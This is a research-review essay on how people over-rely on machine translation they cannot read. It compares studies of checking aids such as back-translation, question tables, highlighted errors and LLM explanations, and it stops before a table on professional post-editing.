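Someone who uses machine translation for a message in an unfamiliar language can't read the original to check the translation. When Martindale and Carpuat ran a pilot survey of such readers in 2018, they knew of no earlier work devoted to measuring users' trust in machine translation.

The study's 89 participants, adults in the United States, read five machine-translated news passages and rated their trust in the system after each one. The first three passages and the last were good translations. For the fourth, some participants saw a good translation, others a clumsy one, and the rest a misleading one (fluent but wrong). After the clumsy translation, average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered as soon as participants read the next good one. The misleading translation had no significant effect on trust.

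People rated the misleading translation about the same even after the researchers showed them a correct human translation that could have alerted them to the error (3.00 before, 3.11 after). Their answers to a question just before this showed that they had all taken in the wrong meaning. The researchers didn't check whether people understood the human translation, so some may have missed the contradiction, and the survey used only one misleading passage.

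### The museum experiment

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether translation errors lead people to make wrong decisions, using the lost-item task in the Washington museum. Their results cover 452 visitors, of whom 63 said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some and 36 said they were highly proficient. About a third of the visitors had never used machine translation.

Each visitor did four rounds. In each round they saw a Spanish message with its English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message, rated their confidence in that choice, and found out whether it was right. The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. Those in the second and third contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three types:

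- **Fluency error without impact:** the English looked wrong but still pointed to the right picture. One translation read "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree". The wrong picture showed a wall of screens with microphones.
- **Adequacy error without impact:** the English had the wrong meaning but still pointed to the right picture.
- **Adequacy error with impact:** the English had the wrong meaning and pointed to the wrong picture.

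The same mistranslation could be harmless or harmful, depending on which wrong picture a visitor was shown. In the message about stepping on letters and signs, for example, "stepped on" became "write". Some visitors had to choose between the correct picture, a floor with letters on it, and one of a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen, so the floor was still the better match. For others, the wrong picture was the wall of sticky notes, which suits "write" much better than the floor does.

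### What the visitors noticed

The results depended heavily on how much Spanish people knew:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Rated fluency errors below correct translations | Rated adequacy errors below correct translations | Chose the right picture less often when the translation was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes |
| Some | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" in the table means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. Only highly proficient visitors noticed every type of error, and only they chose as well when the translation was misleading as when it was not. Knowing some Spanish, as most visitors did, was not enough to protect people from misleading translations.

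The strangest result is that people who knew no Spanish missed even the fluency errors. A reader needs only English to spot "aol", and native English speakers had checked the fluency of the translations beforehand. The group may have been too small, since its 63 people were spread over three error types. Only about 21 would have seen fluency errors, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. People who knew no Spanish may also have taken an odd word for a name, or assumed that the message was odd in Spanish too. Readers in the 2018 survey reacted strongly to clumsy English, but the clumsy passage was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it.

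### Why people relied on bad translations

The confidence ratings don support overconfidence as an explanation for this over-reliance. People with less Spanish were less confident about their choice of picture and gave the translations lower ratings, but their confidence did not fall significantly when the translation was wrong. They seem to have been mildly doubtful throughout, without knowing which sentences to doubt. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who weren't bilingual over-relied on the translations "because they do not know what else to do", not because they were sure of them.

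The task partly explains this, because visitors had to choose a picture and could not request another translation. If the English describes people writing, a reader who knows no Spanish is sensible to choose the wall of notes, even though that choice still counts as over-reliance.

After the four rounds, visitors reported how they had judged the translations: by intuition or with no strategy, by comparing the Spanish with the English, or by relying on their knowledge of Spanish. People whose translations had pointed to the wrong picture were more likely to report comparing the texts. Losing points apparently made them try harder, which is what a forcing function is meant to do. But those without good Spanish still chose badly when the translation was misleading.

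That evidence is indirect. The paper doesn't report whether the people who compared the texts chose better than those who didn't. Each person also saw only two bad translations, so after the first, extra effort could have helped with only one more.

A reader who knows no Spanish can still look for familiar words, but two of the museum's sentences suggest that this check is unreliable. *Me senté en el asiento al frente del auditorio* became "I sat in the seat at the front of the classroom", and *auditorio* looks enough like "auditorium" to raise a doubt. *Vi una historia cobrar vida* ("I saw a story come to life") became "I saw history come to life", and the reader would probably be reassured because *historia* looks like "history". An English speaker reading a letter in Korean would not have even these clues.

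Xiao and colleagues call for techniques that help people compare a translation with its source. They mention forcing functions in this context but leave open how to design them for translation. They also see promise in using questions and answers about the text to expose inconsistencies.

The experiment's procedure already included something like a forcing function, since everyone had to rate the translation before acting on it. No group skipped the rating, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. It wasn't enough for people with little Spanish, as one would expect if their problem was a lack of knowledge rather than habit.

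### Whether the errors changed people's minds

At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translation tool again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 among people who had seen harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 among those who had seen errors that pointed to the wrong picture, and 2.81 among those who had seen fluency errors. Xiao and colleagues report that both lower averages differ significantly from 3.00, and conclude that experiencing the impact of errors can make people reconsider how much to rely on translation.

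The ratings only weakly support that conclusion. The gaps between them are tiny, and the reported standard error of each average is about 0.2. No group saw only correct translations, so there is no baseline. The lowest rating also came from people who saw errors that had done no harm, which suggests that translations that looked bad put people off at least as much as misleading ones did.

The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Participants had no stake in finding the lost item, and the session was too short to show how trust develops. People who volunteer for research in a museum may also read more carefully than most users.

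The researchers constructed the errors, partly by feeding altered Spanish to language models, so the results don't show how often people encounter such errors. A word like "aol" would be unusual in a translation from a current system. The fluent mistranslations are more realistic, and only highly proficient visitors noticed them.

### Reading the original without being able to judge by it

Even people who can read the source may have trouble using it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 English speakers to rate texts that had supposedly been translated from English into Chinese and back, so participants could read both the original and the result. The researchers had prepared all the texts in advance.

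Some participants read simple stories, and others read passages from an old English translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. For each text, the researchers had ChatGPT write an easy-to-read paraphrase, then made a more faithful version by restoring content that the paraphrase had simplified or left out. Each participant saw either the paraphrases or the more faithful versions, but not both.

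People rated the faithful version of the simple stories higher than the easy one, at 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.27. They rated the two versions of the *Meditations* almost identically (5.23 and 5.21), although the faithful version shared much more vocabulary with the original, scoring 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with 0.14 for the easy one.

Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", meaning that people can see the source but can't necessarily use it to judge the translation. Alternatively, participants may have noticed the missing content but not minded, since they were asked only about overall quality and the original was hard to read. The study used only two texts of each kind and tested the easy and faithful versions at different times. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a bilingual who stops to compare a dense contract with its translation will find the errors,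 even if the same comparison would reveal them in a text message.

### Senders who cannot read the translation

Senders have the opposite problem to the museum visitors, because they understand the original but not the translation. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) studied 174 people who spoke English but no Portuguese. The participants recorded short requests, such as asking for medicine at a pharmacy, and one of four speech translation systems translated each one into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation's quality.

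The senders rated each translation twice for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it. The first time, they saw only their own message and the Portuguese translation, which they couldn't read. The second time, they also saw the Portuguese speaker's results and the bilingual's score. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied) in brackets.

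| Senders | Before seeing the results | After seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 (0.86) | 3.87 (1.15) |
| Black Americans | 3.68 (0.91) | 3.48 (1.18) |
| Hindi speakers | 3.76 (0.88) | 3.35 (1.20) |

The average ratings fell only a little, but ratings became more varied in every group. Before they saw the results, senders gave most translations fairly similar, favourable ratings. Afterwards, they separated good translations from bad more sharply. No group rated the translations twice without new information, so some of the change could come from being asked again. Attanasio and colleagues also gave senders a report from people who can read the translation, which ordinary users rarely have.

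### Learning when to pay for a better translation

People may not learn much about which translations to doubt from the way they try out a new tool. He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, analysed 6,723 comments posted when Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, introduced automatic translation in January 2025. Users tested the feature mainly on slang, abbreviations and codes, and were pleased when it could translate them. They seldom tested ordinary language. He warns that this could lead to uncritical acceptance. Success with slang is weak evidence that the system will translate an everyday sentence correctly.

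Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested learning more directly. A mental model here is a person's understanding of where a system tends to succeed or fail. The 45 participants, recruited online, played a game in which they could accept a machine translation or pay for a professional one, an option the museum visitors did not have.

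In each of 16 rounds, participants could listen to a French passage and read its English machine translation, along with a multiple-choice question about the content. For each sentence, they either kept the machine translation or requested a professional re-translation. A question-answering program then used the resulting text to choose an answer, so that participants couldn't rely on their general knowledge.

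A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence re-translated, so each re-translation in a four-sentence passage took off 3 points. A wrong answer lost 6 points. The machine translation was good enough for the program to answer correctly in 5 of the 16 passages. In the other 11, it contained an error that made the program fail.

Someone who accepted every translation would therefore get 5 answers right and finish with −6 points, while someone who had everything re-translated would get all 16 right and finish with zero. To score well, participants had to identify the sentence that mattered, usually one per passage.

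Participants improved on average as the game went on, but how much depended on their French. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. People with basic French made little or no progress and tended to request more re-translations as they went, apparently to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. The game didn't separate out people with no French, and Han and colleagues leave open how to help them.

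People most readily learned to spot incomplete or unnatural English and mistakes caused by similar sounds or noisy audio. In their notes, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal translations. They were worst at using the topic of a passage as a clue, although the system made more mistakes on sport than on science. Much of what they learned would therefore be little help against a fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

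### Marked errors and unnecessary re-translations

A third of the participants played without any checking aid, a third saw a written transcript of the French, and the rest saw the translation with likely errors highlighted. The last column of the table shows how much people had re-translated in the rounds they got right, estimated from the average scores and the scoring rules.

| | Correct answers | Average score | Sentences re-translated (estimate) |
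|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 64.6% | 46.9 | 35% |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 38% |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 | 50% |

People who saw highlights got the most answers right but had the lowest scores, because they often requested a re-translation wherever they saw a highlight. The highlights marked errors without indicating which ones mattered to the question. Many presumably didn't, so replacing those sentences lost points without helping people answer.

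Han and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning over-reliance on the highlighting. These people under-relied on the translation itself, since they paid to replace sentences that were good enough. Whether that is a bad result depends on how expensive re-translation is compared with the harm a mistake would do. In this game, people lost only 6 points for a wrong answer. For a hospital's discharge instructions, paying for a few unnecessary re-translations could be much better than missing one serious error.

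Transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French most. Their average score was 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 without any aid. People with basic French scored slightly lower with a transcript (34.0, compared with 39.6), which makes sense because a French transcript is little use to someone who can't read French. Fluent speakers scored 71.0 without any aid and lower with either aid, and the researchers suspect those with transcripts listened less carefully. These groups had only four to seven people each, so the differences between them are very uncertain.

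The software that highlighted errors also had a correct English version of each passage to compare with the machine translation. An ordinary app couldn't make this comparison, because people who need a translation don't have a correct one to give it.

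## Experiments that give users a way to check a translation

An app can give users a way to check a translation even when there is no correct version to compare it with. Most experiments on these aids concern senders, who must decide whether to use a translation they can't read. Xiao and colleagues concluded that museum visitors who weren't bilingual often over-relied on translations because they had no way to evaluate them and no alternative. If senders are in the same position, an aid that gives them information for evaluating a translation should help them more than a pause would.

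### Four aids for one sentence

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for English speakers judging Spanish translations of guidance on COVID-19. To see how the aids differ, suppose the English sentence "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold" is translated with *muy graves* ("very serious") instead of *muy leves* ("very mild"). The sentence and the two questions in the table come from the study's materials, but the mistake and the rest of the output are made up.

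| Aid | What the sender sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | The Spanish sentence, with *muy graves* shaded as a critical error |
| Explanation | "The translation describes the symptoms as very serious, but the original describes them as very mild." |
| Back-translation | "Some patients have very serious symptoms, similar to a cold." |
| Question table | *What kind of symptoms do some patients have?* Original: very mild symptoms. Translation: very serious symptoms. *What are the symptoms similar to?* Original: a cold. Translation: a cold. |

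The highlights came from a quality estimation program, which marked words it classified as wrong and rated each error as minor, major or critical. If it found nothing, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors". The weakness is that the highlights are on the Spanish words, so a sender who knows no Spanish learns that something may be wrong with *muy graves* but not what it means. In Han and colleagues' speech translation game, the highlights were on English text that the players could read.

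The researchers generated the explanations by asking a language model, Llama 3.3, to assess each translation in fewer than three sentences. A sender can understand the explanation but can't check it against the Spanish. If the model misses a mistake and praises the translation, the praise reads as well as a correct assessment would.

The back-translations came from Google Translate. They let the sender compare two English texts, which requires no Spanish, but a difference between the two could have arisen in the translation into Spanish or in the translation back into English.

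The question table builds on the back-translation. A language model writes questions about the English original, then answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appear in orange and differing ones in blue. The sender doesn't have to search the whole text, but the table can expose an error only if it survives in the back-translation and one of the questions covers it. Each translation had between two and three questions on average. In the example, all the answers would have been orange if the model had asked only what the symptoms were similar to.

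### Deciding whether to share a translation

Ki and colleagues recruited 73 people in the United States who were fluent in English and knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined that it was 2020 and they wanted to pass official guidance to a neighbour who spoke only Spanish. For each of 20 translations, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same translation with one of the four aids and answered both questions again. One person failed both attention checks, which left 18 people per aid.

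Five bilingual people had judged the translations beforehand. Ten were safe to share, though half had small flaws such as spelling mistakes. The other ten needed review, and nine of them contained a critical error, usually changed or missing information. Someone guessing would therefore be right half the time.

| Aid | First decision correct | Final decision correct | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
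| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the one from highlighting. Final decisions were significantly better with the question table than with the highlights or the explanations, but not significantly better than with the back-translations.

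The paper gives larger figures for the individual gains, such as 18.7% for back-translation, because these are relative increases (71.6 is 18.7% more than 60.3). The average gain the researchers report across the four aids, 8.32%, is in percentage points. Anyone who reads the 18.7% as percentage points too will overestimate the benefit of back-translation by about two thirds.

Back-translation improved decisions about as much as the question table did, and anyone can get a back-translation from a free translation app. Ki and colleagues describe the question table as the most effective aid. The people who used it had the highest final score, but they were also the most accurate before they saw it.

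The researchers also measured confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (s × c/5)

Here N is the number of decisions, c is the confidence rating for each decision, and s is +1 if the decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. Two people who each get one decision right and one wrong can have very different scores:

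- Right with confidence 5, wrong with confidence 2: (1.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3
- Right with confidence 2, wrong with confidence 5: (0.4 − 1.0) / 2 = −0.3

Final confidence-weighted scores were 0.24 with highlights, 0.35 with explanations, 0.39 with back-translations and 0.49 with question tables. The average rise was 0.153, or 15.3 points on a scale multiplied by 100. Plain accuracy rose by 8.3 points, so Ki and colleagues infer that the aids did more for well-calibrated confidence than for accuracy alone. But the weighted scale runs from −1 to 1, which makes it twice as long as the accuracy scale. For someone who is always fully confident, an 8.3-point rise in accuracy adds 16.6 points to the weighted score. The figures are therefore roughly what one would expect if people simply made more correct decisions.

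People were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Before they saw an aid, they judged 73% of the good translations correctly but only 51% of the bad ones, which is no better than guessing. With question tables, the figures were 85% and 69%, and with back-translations, they were 81% and 62%. Explanations were the only aid with which the difference was not significant (71% and 68%).

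### Over-relying on the aid or on the translation

A person given a checking aid can over-rely on the aid as well as on the translation. Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" for switching from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid, and "under-reliance" for keeping a wrong decision after seeing it. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, over-reliance meant following the AI's wrong suggestion. The equivalent in translation is accepting a bad translation, whatever one thought of it at first.

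The paper gives how often people made each kind of change, which is enough to calculate both measures. The last two columns of the table come from those counts, which differ slightly from the averages given above.

| Aid | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Bad translations accepted, before and after | Good translations rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 10.0% | 25.6% | 53% → 46% | 27% → 25% |
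| Explanation | 13.3% | 18.1% | 47% → 32% | 27% → 31% |
| Back-translation | 7.2% | 21.1% | 49% → 38% | 31% → 19% |
| Question table | 7.8% | 15.3% | 46% → 31% | 22% → 15% |

Explanations caused the most over-reliance on the researchers' measure, but on the older measure they were among the best aids, because they reduced the acceptance of bad translations as much as question tables did. The two results are compatible because 31 of the 48 changes from right to wrong that followed an explanation involved rejecting a good translation. In those cases, people may have relied too little on the translation because they relied too much on the explanation.

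Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, a far larger share than most people encounter. Explanations improved decisions about bad translations by about 16 percentage points and worsened decisions about good ones by about 4, so by the net-effect formula they help overall only when more than about one translation in five is bad. This threshold is uncertain because the loss amounts to only seven decisions, and a newer language model would probably write more accurate explanations than Llama 3.3. The back-translations and question tables have no such threshold, because people who used them made better decisions about both good and bad translations.

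"Under-reliance" is also a doubtful name for keeping a wrong answer, since the person may have been following misleading advice from the aid. Ki and colleagues estimated which verdict each aid implied and chose the translations so that these verdicts were right in 9 to 11 of the 20 cases, depending on the aid.

Yet people made the right decision 65% to 77% of the time, far more often than if they had followed those verdicts. One reason may be that the researchers had to estimate the verdicts by computer. For back-translations, they used an overall quality score, and a text that swaps "mild" for "serious" can score well because the rest is right. A person who compares the two sentences can still see that the difference is important. One participant said the colours in the table were useful for this when one text had "mild" and the other "severe".

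The comments also suggest that people used the aids differently. Someone who had the question table wrote, "if the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again". Someone who had explanations wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People rated explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful (4.39 out of 5 for all three), so their ratings were a poor guide to which aid improved their decisions most.

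### What deciding first contributed

Everyone in this experiment had to decide before seeing the checking aid, which is itself a forcing function. The experiment can't show what this added, because no group saw the aid from the start. Deciding first might even have made people stick to their first answer. In every group, people stayed wrong more often than they changed from right to wrong, but the same could have happened without the first decision.

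To test whether people improved simply through repetition, the researchers added a useful control group of 18 more people, who judged every translation twice with no aid. Their accuracy was 61.3% the first time and 60.5% the second. They also found the task more mentally demanding than any other group did.

The experiment shows that a second look achieves little when people have nothing new to look at, which suggests that their problem was missing knowledge rather than habit. It is not a full test of a forcing function, because nobody in the control group could act on the first decision or wait for further advice.

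### Doctors and discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 65 doctors in the United States 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations. None of the doctors knew Chinese. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, assuming an interpreter had already explained the instructions aloud.

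All the doctors first judged the sentences without an aid. Then 35 of the doctors judged them again with a back-translation, and the other 30 did so with an automatic quality estimate. The estimate was one of three statements: that the translation's meaning was consistent with the original, that it kept most of the meaning, or that it kept only some and missed significant parts.

Three bilingual doctors had classified 15 of the translations as adequate and 13 as inadequate, and had rated how much harm each could do. They considered one translation life-threatening. The original listed the drugs a patient with epilepsy should restart and prescribed a week of another drug as a "bridge". The Chinese translation called the diagnosis "seizure of seizure" and made the word "bridge" part of the drug's name.

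Quality estimates improved the doctors' confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6 (the paper appears to multiply these scores by 100). Back-translation made no significant difference, with scores of 7.9 before and 8.6 after. On the dangerous sentences, however, the doctors with back-translations did much better:

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimate |
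|---|---|---|---|
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Restart epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The quality estimates were often too high. Nine of the translations carried a moderate or greater risk, but the program gave only two of them its lowest rating and rated two others as consistent with the original. Quality estimation programs learn to predict the overall quality of a translation, so a sentence with one wrong word can get a good rating even if that word is the dose.

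Back-translation helped a lot with dangerous sentences but little overall, so it must have done less well on other sentences. Doctors with quality estimates did better on adequate translations than those with back-translations, which suggests that back-translation made some adequate Chinese translations look wrong. The better aid depends on how much harm each mistake does. Withholding an adequate translation leaves the patient with only a memory of what the interpreter said, while handing over a dangerous one could lead the patient to take the wrong medicine. Confidence-weighted accuracy counts the two mistakes equally.

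The experiment also overstates how often doctors would see an inadequate translation, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions and 2% of its Spanish ones could have caused significant harm. At those rates, most of a doctor's decisions would be about harmless translations, and false alarms would accumulate.

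Back-translation helped overall in the COVID-19 experiment but not in this one. This may be because Spanish is closer to English than Chinese is, so translating into Spanish and back probably distorts the text less. The kind of error may also matter. Ki and colleagues created errors by altering correct human translations, whereas Mehandru and colleagues used errors that Google Translate had made. Google Translate then translated those sentences back, and could repeat or undo its own mistakes.

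### More confidence without better translations

Senders who see a disappointing back-translation can also reword the original and try again. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. They asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to make a special request to a hotel. Participants typed their message in English, watched the translation appear, and could edit the English until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5. Depending on the form, they also saw a back-translation, red highlighting on words that might cause trouble, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or none.

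Across 2,486 completed forms, seeing a back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the translations slightly higher when participants had seen a back-translation, but the difference was not significant. Participants' confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of their translations (0.14).

Rewording sometimes worked well. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the system produced the Czech word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the mistake. But another participant made the Czech worse by changing "has expired" to "is out of date" in a question about an identity document.

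Zouhar and colleagues compared earlier versions of messages with the final ones, which helps explain why quality didn't improve. When participants had only a back-translation to guide them, the final translations matched the English they had typed better than the earlier ones did, by 0.33 points out of 5. But the English had drifted from what the form was supposed to express by 0.24 points, which cancelled most of the improvement. They suspect that their raters were sometimes too strict and treated harmless rewording as a change of meaning.

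Many of the people whom a back-translation reassured had good reason to be more confident, since the average translation scored 4.19 out of 5 for quality. The danger is that back-translation also reassures people about bad translations. The experiment didn't test this directly, because participants were trying to produce a good translation and didn't have to decide whether to reject one.

Confidence-weighted accuracy can rise even when people's decisions don't improve. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 3 scores 0.12. If an aid raises that person's confidence to 5 without improving their decisions, the score rises to 0.20. An aid that only reassures people can therefore appear to improve reliance, which is a reason to look first at plain accuracy on good and bad translations.

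### How a back-translation can mislead

A back-translation can make a correct translation look wrong or a wrong one look correct. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives an example of each from the online translators of the time. In one, "Select this link to look at our home page" was translated into acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A sender would have blamed the Italian, though the error arose in the translation back into English.

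In the other example, the phrase "tit for tat" became meaningless Portuguese (*melharuco para o tat*) but came back into English as "tit for tat". The system had translated the idiom piece by piece, and reversing the process restored the original. Somers also translated whole texts with five systems and found that automatic scores for the round trip poorly predicted scores for the first translation.

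*Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings (2021)* describes sentences that a system copied instead of translating. Translating them back into English left them unchanged, so a program that compared the two English versions gave them a perfect score. A human sender would probably notice English words in a message meant to be in Spanish, but might miss one copied phrase in a long text written in the Latin alphabet.

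Today's systems garble fewer sentences, so they should introduce fewer obvious errors. Hidden errors may be harder to eliminate, because a system that has learned what a text usually means can correct a mistake unasked. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) demonstrated this with operator manuals for farm machinery. It planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages, such as a wrong number, a missing "not", or a "must" weakened to "should", and then used a small language model to translate the passages back into English.

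Before any special training, the model's back-translations preserved 94% of the weakened obligations, so an English reader could have spotted them. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, as a company might do to improve its translations. The standard quality scores went up, but only 30% of the weakened obligations remained visible in the back-translations. In one case, an altered Estonian sentence meant that used oil "should" be collected. The trained model translated it back as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company", which hid the error.

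The training material explains part of this. English manuals often use "must" where other languages use a plain command, so the model learned to write "must" even when the text it was translating had no equivalent. Numbers were much less affected, with 93% of the errors planted in them still visible after training. Oksanen used a small model and one manufacturer's manuals, so the effect may be larger or smaller in general translation apps. It could still arise there, because any system that is good at inferring the intended meaning may infer it even from a wrong translation. A chatbot that translates back within the same conversation can also use the original English, which is still in its input.

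Even an accurate back-translation is useful only if the sender notices how it differs from the original. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, people could read both English texts, but their ratings of the philosophical passages didn't reflect how much content was missing. The question table might help by breaking a difficult text into separate facts. The speech translation study by Attanasio and colleagues offers some support for this, since scores based on questions and answers were much better than standard quality scores at predicting how usable people found a translation.

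### Checking the two texts directly

Another option is to have a program compare the original with the translation directly and point out differences, without back-translating. Oksanen trained the same small model to do this, using manuals with planted errors. Training raised the share of test errors it detected from 19%, which was close to chance, to 91%. It caught 96% of the weakened obligations, most of which the trained back-translator hid. It still missed some kinds of error, including every change of a torque unit from "Nm" to "N". A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught all of those changes, but it also flagged harmless differences in how languages write numbers.

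The direct checker did much worse on real translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered passages in Finnish, but Oksanen found that only one of the 20 differed in meaning from the English. Most of the others used normal Finnish ways of expressing an obligation or a prohibition. A sender who knew no Finnish couldn't have told the real problem from the 19 false alarms.

Aids that rank passages by risk have a similar difficulty. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References? (2026)* reports a test on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, chosen to include many risky ones. Flagging the fifth that changed most in back-translation caught 67% of the major errors, but more than three quarters of those flagged had no major error. A simpler score that didn't use back-translation caught 71%. Such rankings could save a Pali expert a lot of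 reading, but someone who can't read Pali would still have to decide what to do with hundreds of flagged passages.

All the aids here are also much easier to design for senders than for readers. A reader who knows only Spanish gains nothing from a back-translation into English. Ki and colleagues suggest that explanations for such readers would have to be in Spanish, and that a question table would have to be built differently, with questions drawn from the back-translation. They haven't yet tested either with readers.

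Oksanen also did not test how people would use the direct checker, which labels a passage "Same meaning" when it finds no difference. Oksanen warns that reviewers may come to trust this label and skim the passages that carry it. The checker missed about one in eleven planted errors, and reviewers who trust the label would skim the passages containing them.

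## Translation practice in which a person must edit or confirm

Some translation tools and workplaces already require someone to approve a machine-translated sentence, correct a draft or pass it to a translator for review before it is used. People rarely call these steps forcing functions, and most research on them measures speed, satisfaction or quality instead of over-reliance. This research still gives some idea of what people do when a translation doesn't go straight to its reader.

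### Labelling or editing a message before sending it

Many people who use machine translation know some of the target language, and may recognise a bad sentence without being able to write a better one. *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (Xiao, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compared three chat tools for such users. The study had 45 pairs, each made up of a recent Chinese immigrant to the United States and a native English speaker with experience of choosing a home there. The immigrants typically rated their own English as middling.

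The pairs spent 30 minutes discussing by text which of two houses would suit a fictional family. The immigrant, or seeker, had information about the family, such as its income. The native speaker, or helper, had information about the houses, such as local price trends. Seekers wrote in Mandarin and saw the English translation before it went to the helper. What they could do with it depended on the tool:

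- **Label:** they could give the translation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which the helper saw with the message.
- **Edit:** they could rewrite the English.
- **Edit with hints:** they could rewrite the English and look at two paraphrases from a language model.

Afterwards, both people rated how much control the seeker had over what the messages conveyed. They also ranked five considerations, such as cost and schooling, by importance to the family. The researchers scored the agreement between the two rankings from 0 to 1.

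| | Label | Edit | Edit with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker's control, rated by the seeker (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| Seeker's control, rated by the helper (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.73 | 5.87 |
| Topics raised by the pair | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Seeker's follow-up messages per topic | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Agreement between the two rankings | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Seekers who could edit felt significantly more in control, although their helpers noticed no significant difference. These pairs also raised more topics, but the seekers followed up each one less, and seeker and helper agreed significantly less about what mattered to the family.

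A follow-up message could be important. In one conversation, a seeker asked whether a single-storey house would be easier than one with three floors. The helper asked whether anyone had trouble with stairs, and the seeker explained that the children were six and eight and might get hurt. Without that explanation, the helper would have advised on the wrong problem.

Xiao, Hancock and colleagues suggest that editing used up attention that seekers would otherwise have given to the conversation. That is plausible, but two of their results don't fit it well. Seekers rated the workload about the same with all three tools. By my rough calculation (topics multiplied by follow-ups per topic), seekers in every group also wrote about 23 follow-up messages on average, so those who edited seem to have spread a similar number of follow-ups over more topics. I used the figures for individual speakers because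 the paper's averages for whole pairs contradict its own description of them.

Labelling may have helped in a way that editing didn't, because it lets seekers act on a doubt about a translation without knowing enough English to resolve it. A seeker who has marked a translation as bad has a reason to explain the point again in another message, and the helper knows to be careful with the first one.

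The experiment has no group that used ordinary machine translation, so it can't show whether editing damaged the pairs' understanding or labelling improved it. Two people can also share a misunderstanding, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. And the researchers did not count how many mistranslations seekers caught and how many they sent, which a study of over-reliance would need to do.

The tools did not force anyone to edit, either. Seekers with hints looked at the paraphrases for 30% of their messages and used wording from them in 20%. Compulsory editing would presumably have taken more of the half hour. The researchers recommend encouraging people to edit only where a misunderstanding would be serious. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommended using forcing functions selectively.

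### Professionals who correct a draft

Professional translators who post-edit have the knowledge to find errors, which most users lack, and are paid to find them. But they see the machine's draft from the start, which is called "concurrent advice" in research on AI advice. A translator in a hurry could accept a sentence that they would never have written.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often this happens. In the main part of the study, 24 professionals corrected machine translations of the same 64 documents from English into Italian or Dutch. The documents were medical abstracts and social media posts, with about 8,700 English words in total. The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by removing a "not", swapping two numbers or changing an acronym.

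A quarter of the translators saw the plain draft. The others saw highlights on words that might be wrong, which came from one of three sources:

- **Other translators:** the highlights marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.
- **Trained program:** a quality estimation program had learned to find errors from examples marked by people.
- **Model's uncertainty:** the highlights marked words about which the translation system itself was unsure.

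Other professionals then counted the errors remaining in a sample of 148 passages. The last two columns of the table give the average number of major errors per translator. The unedited machine translations of these passages had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

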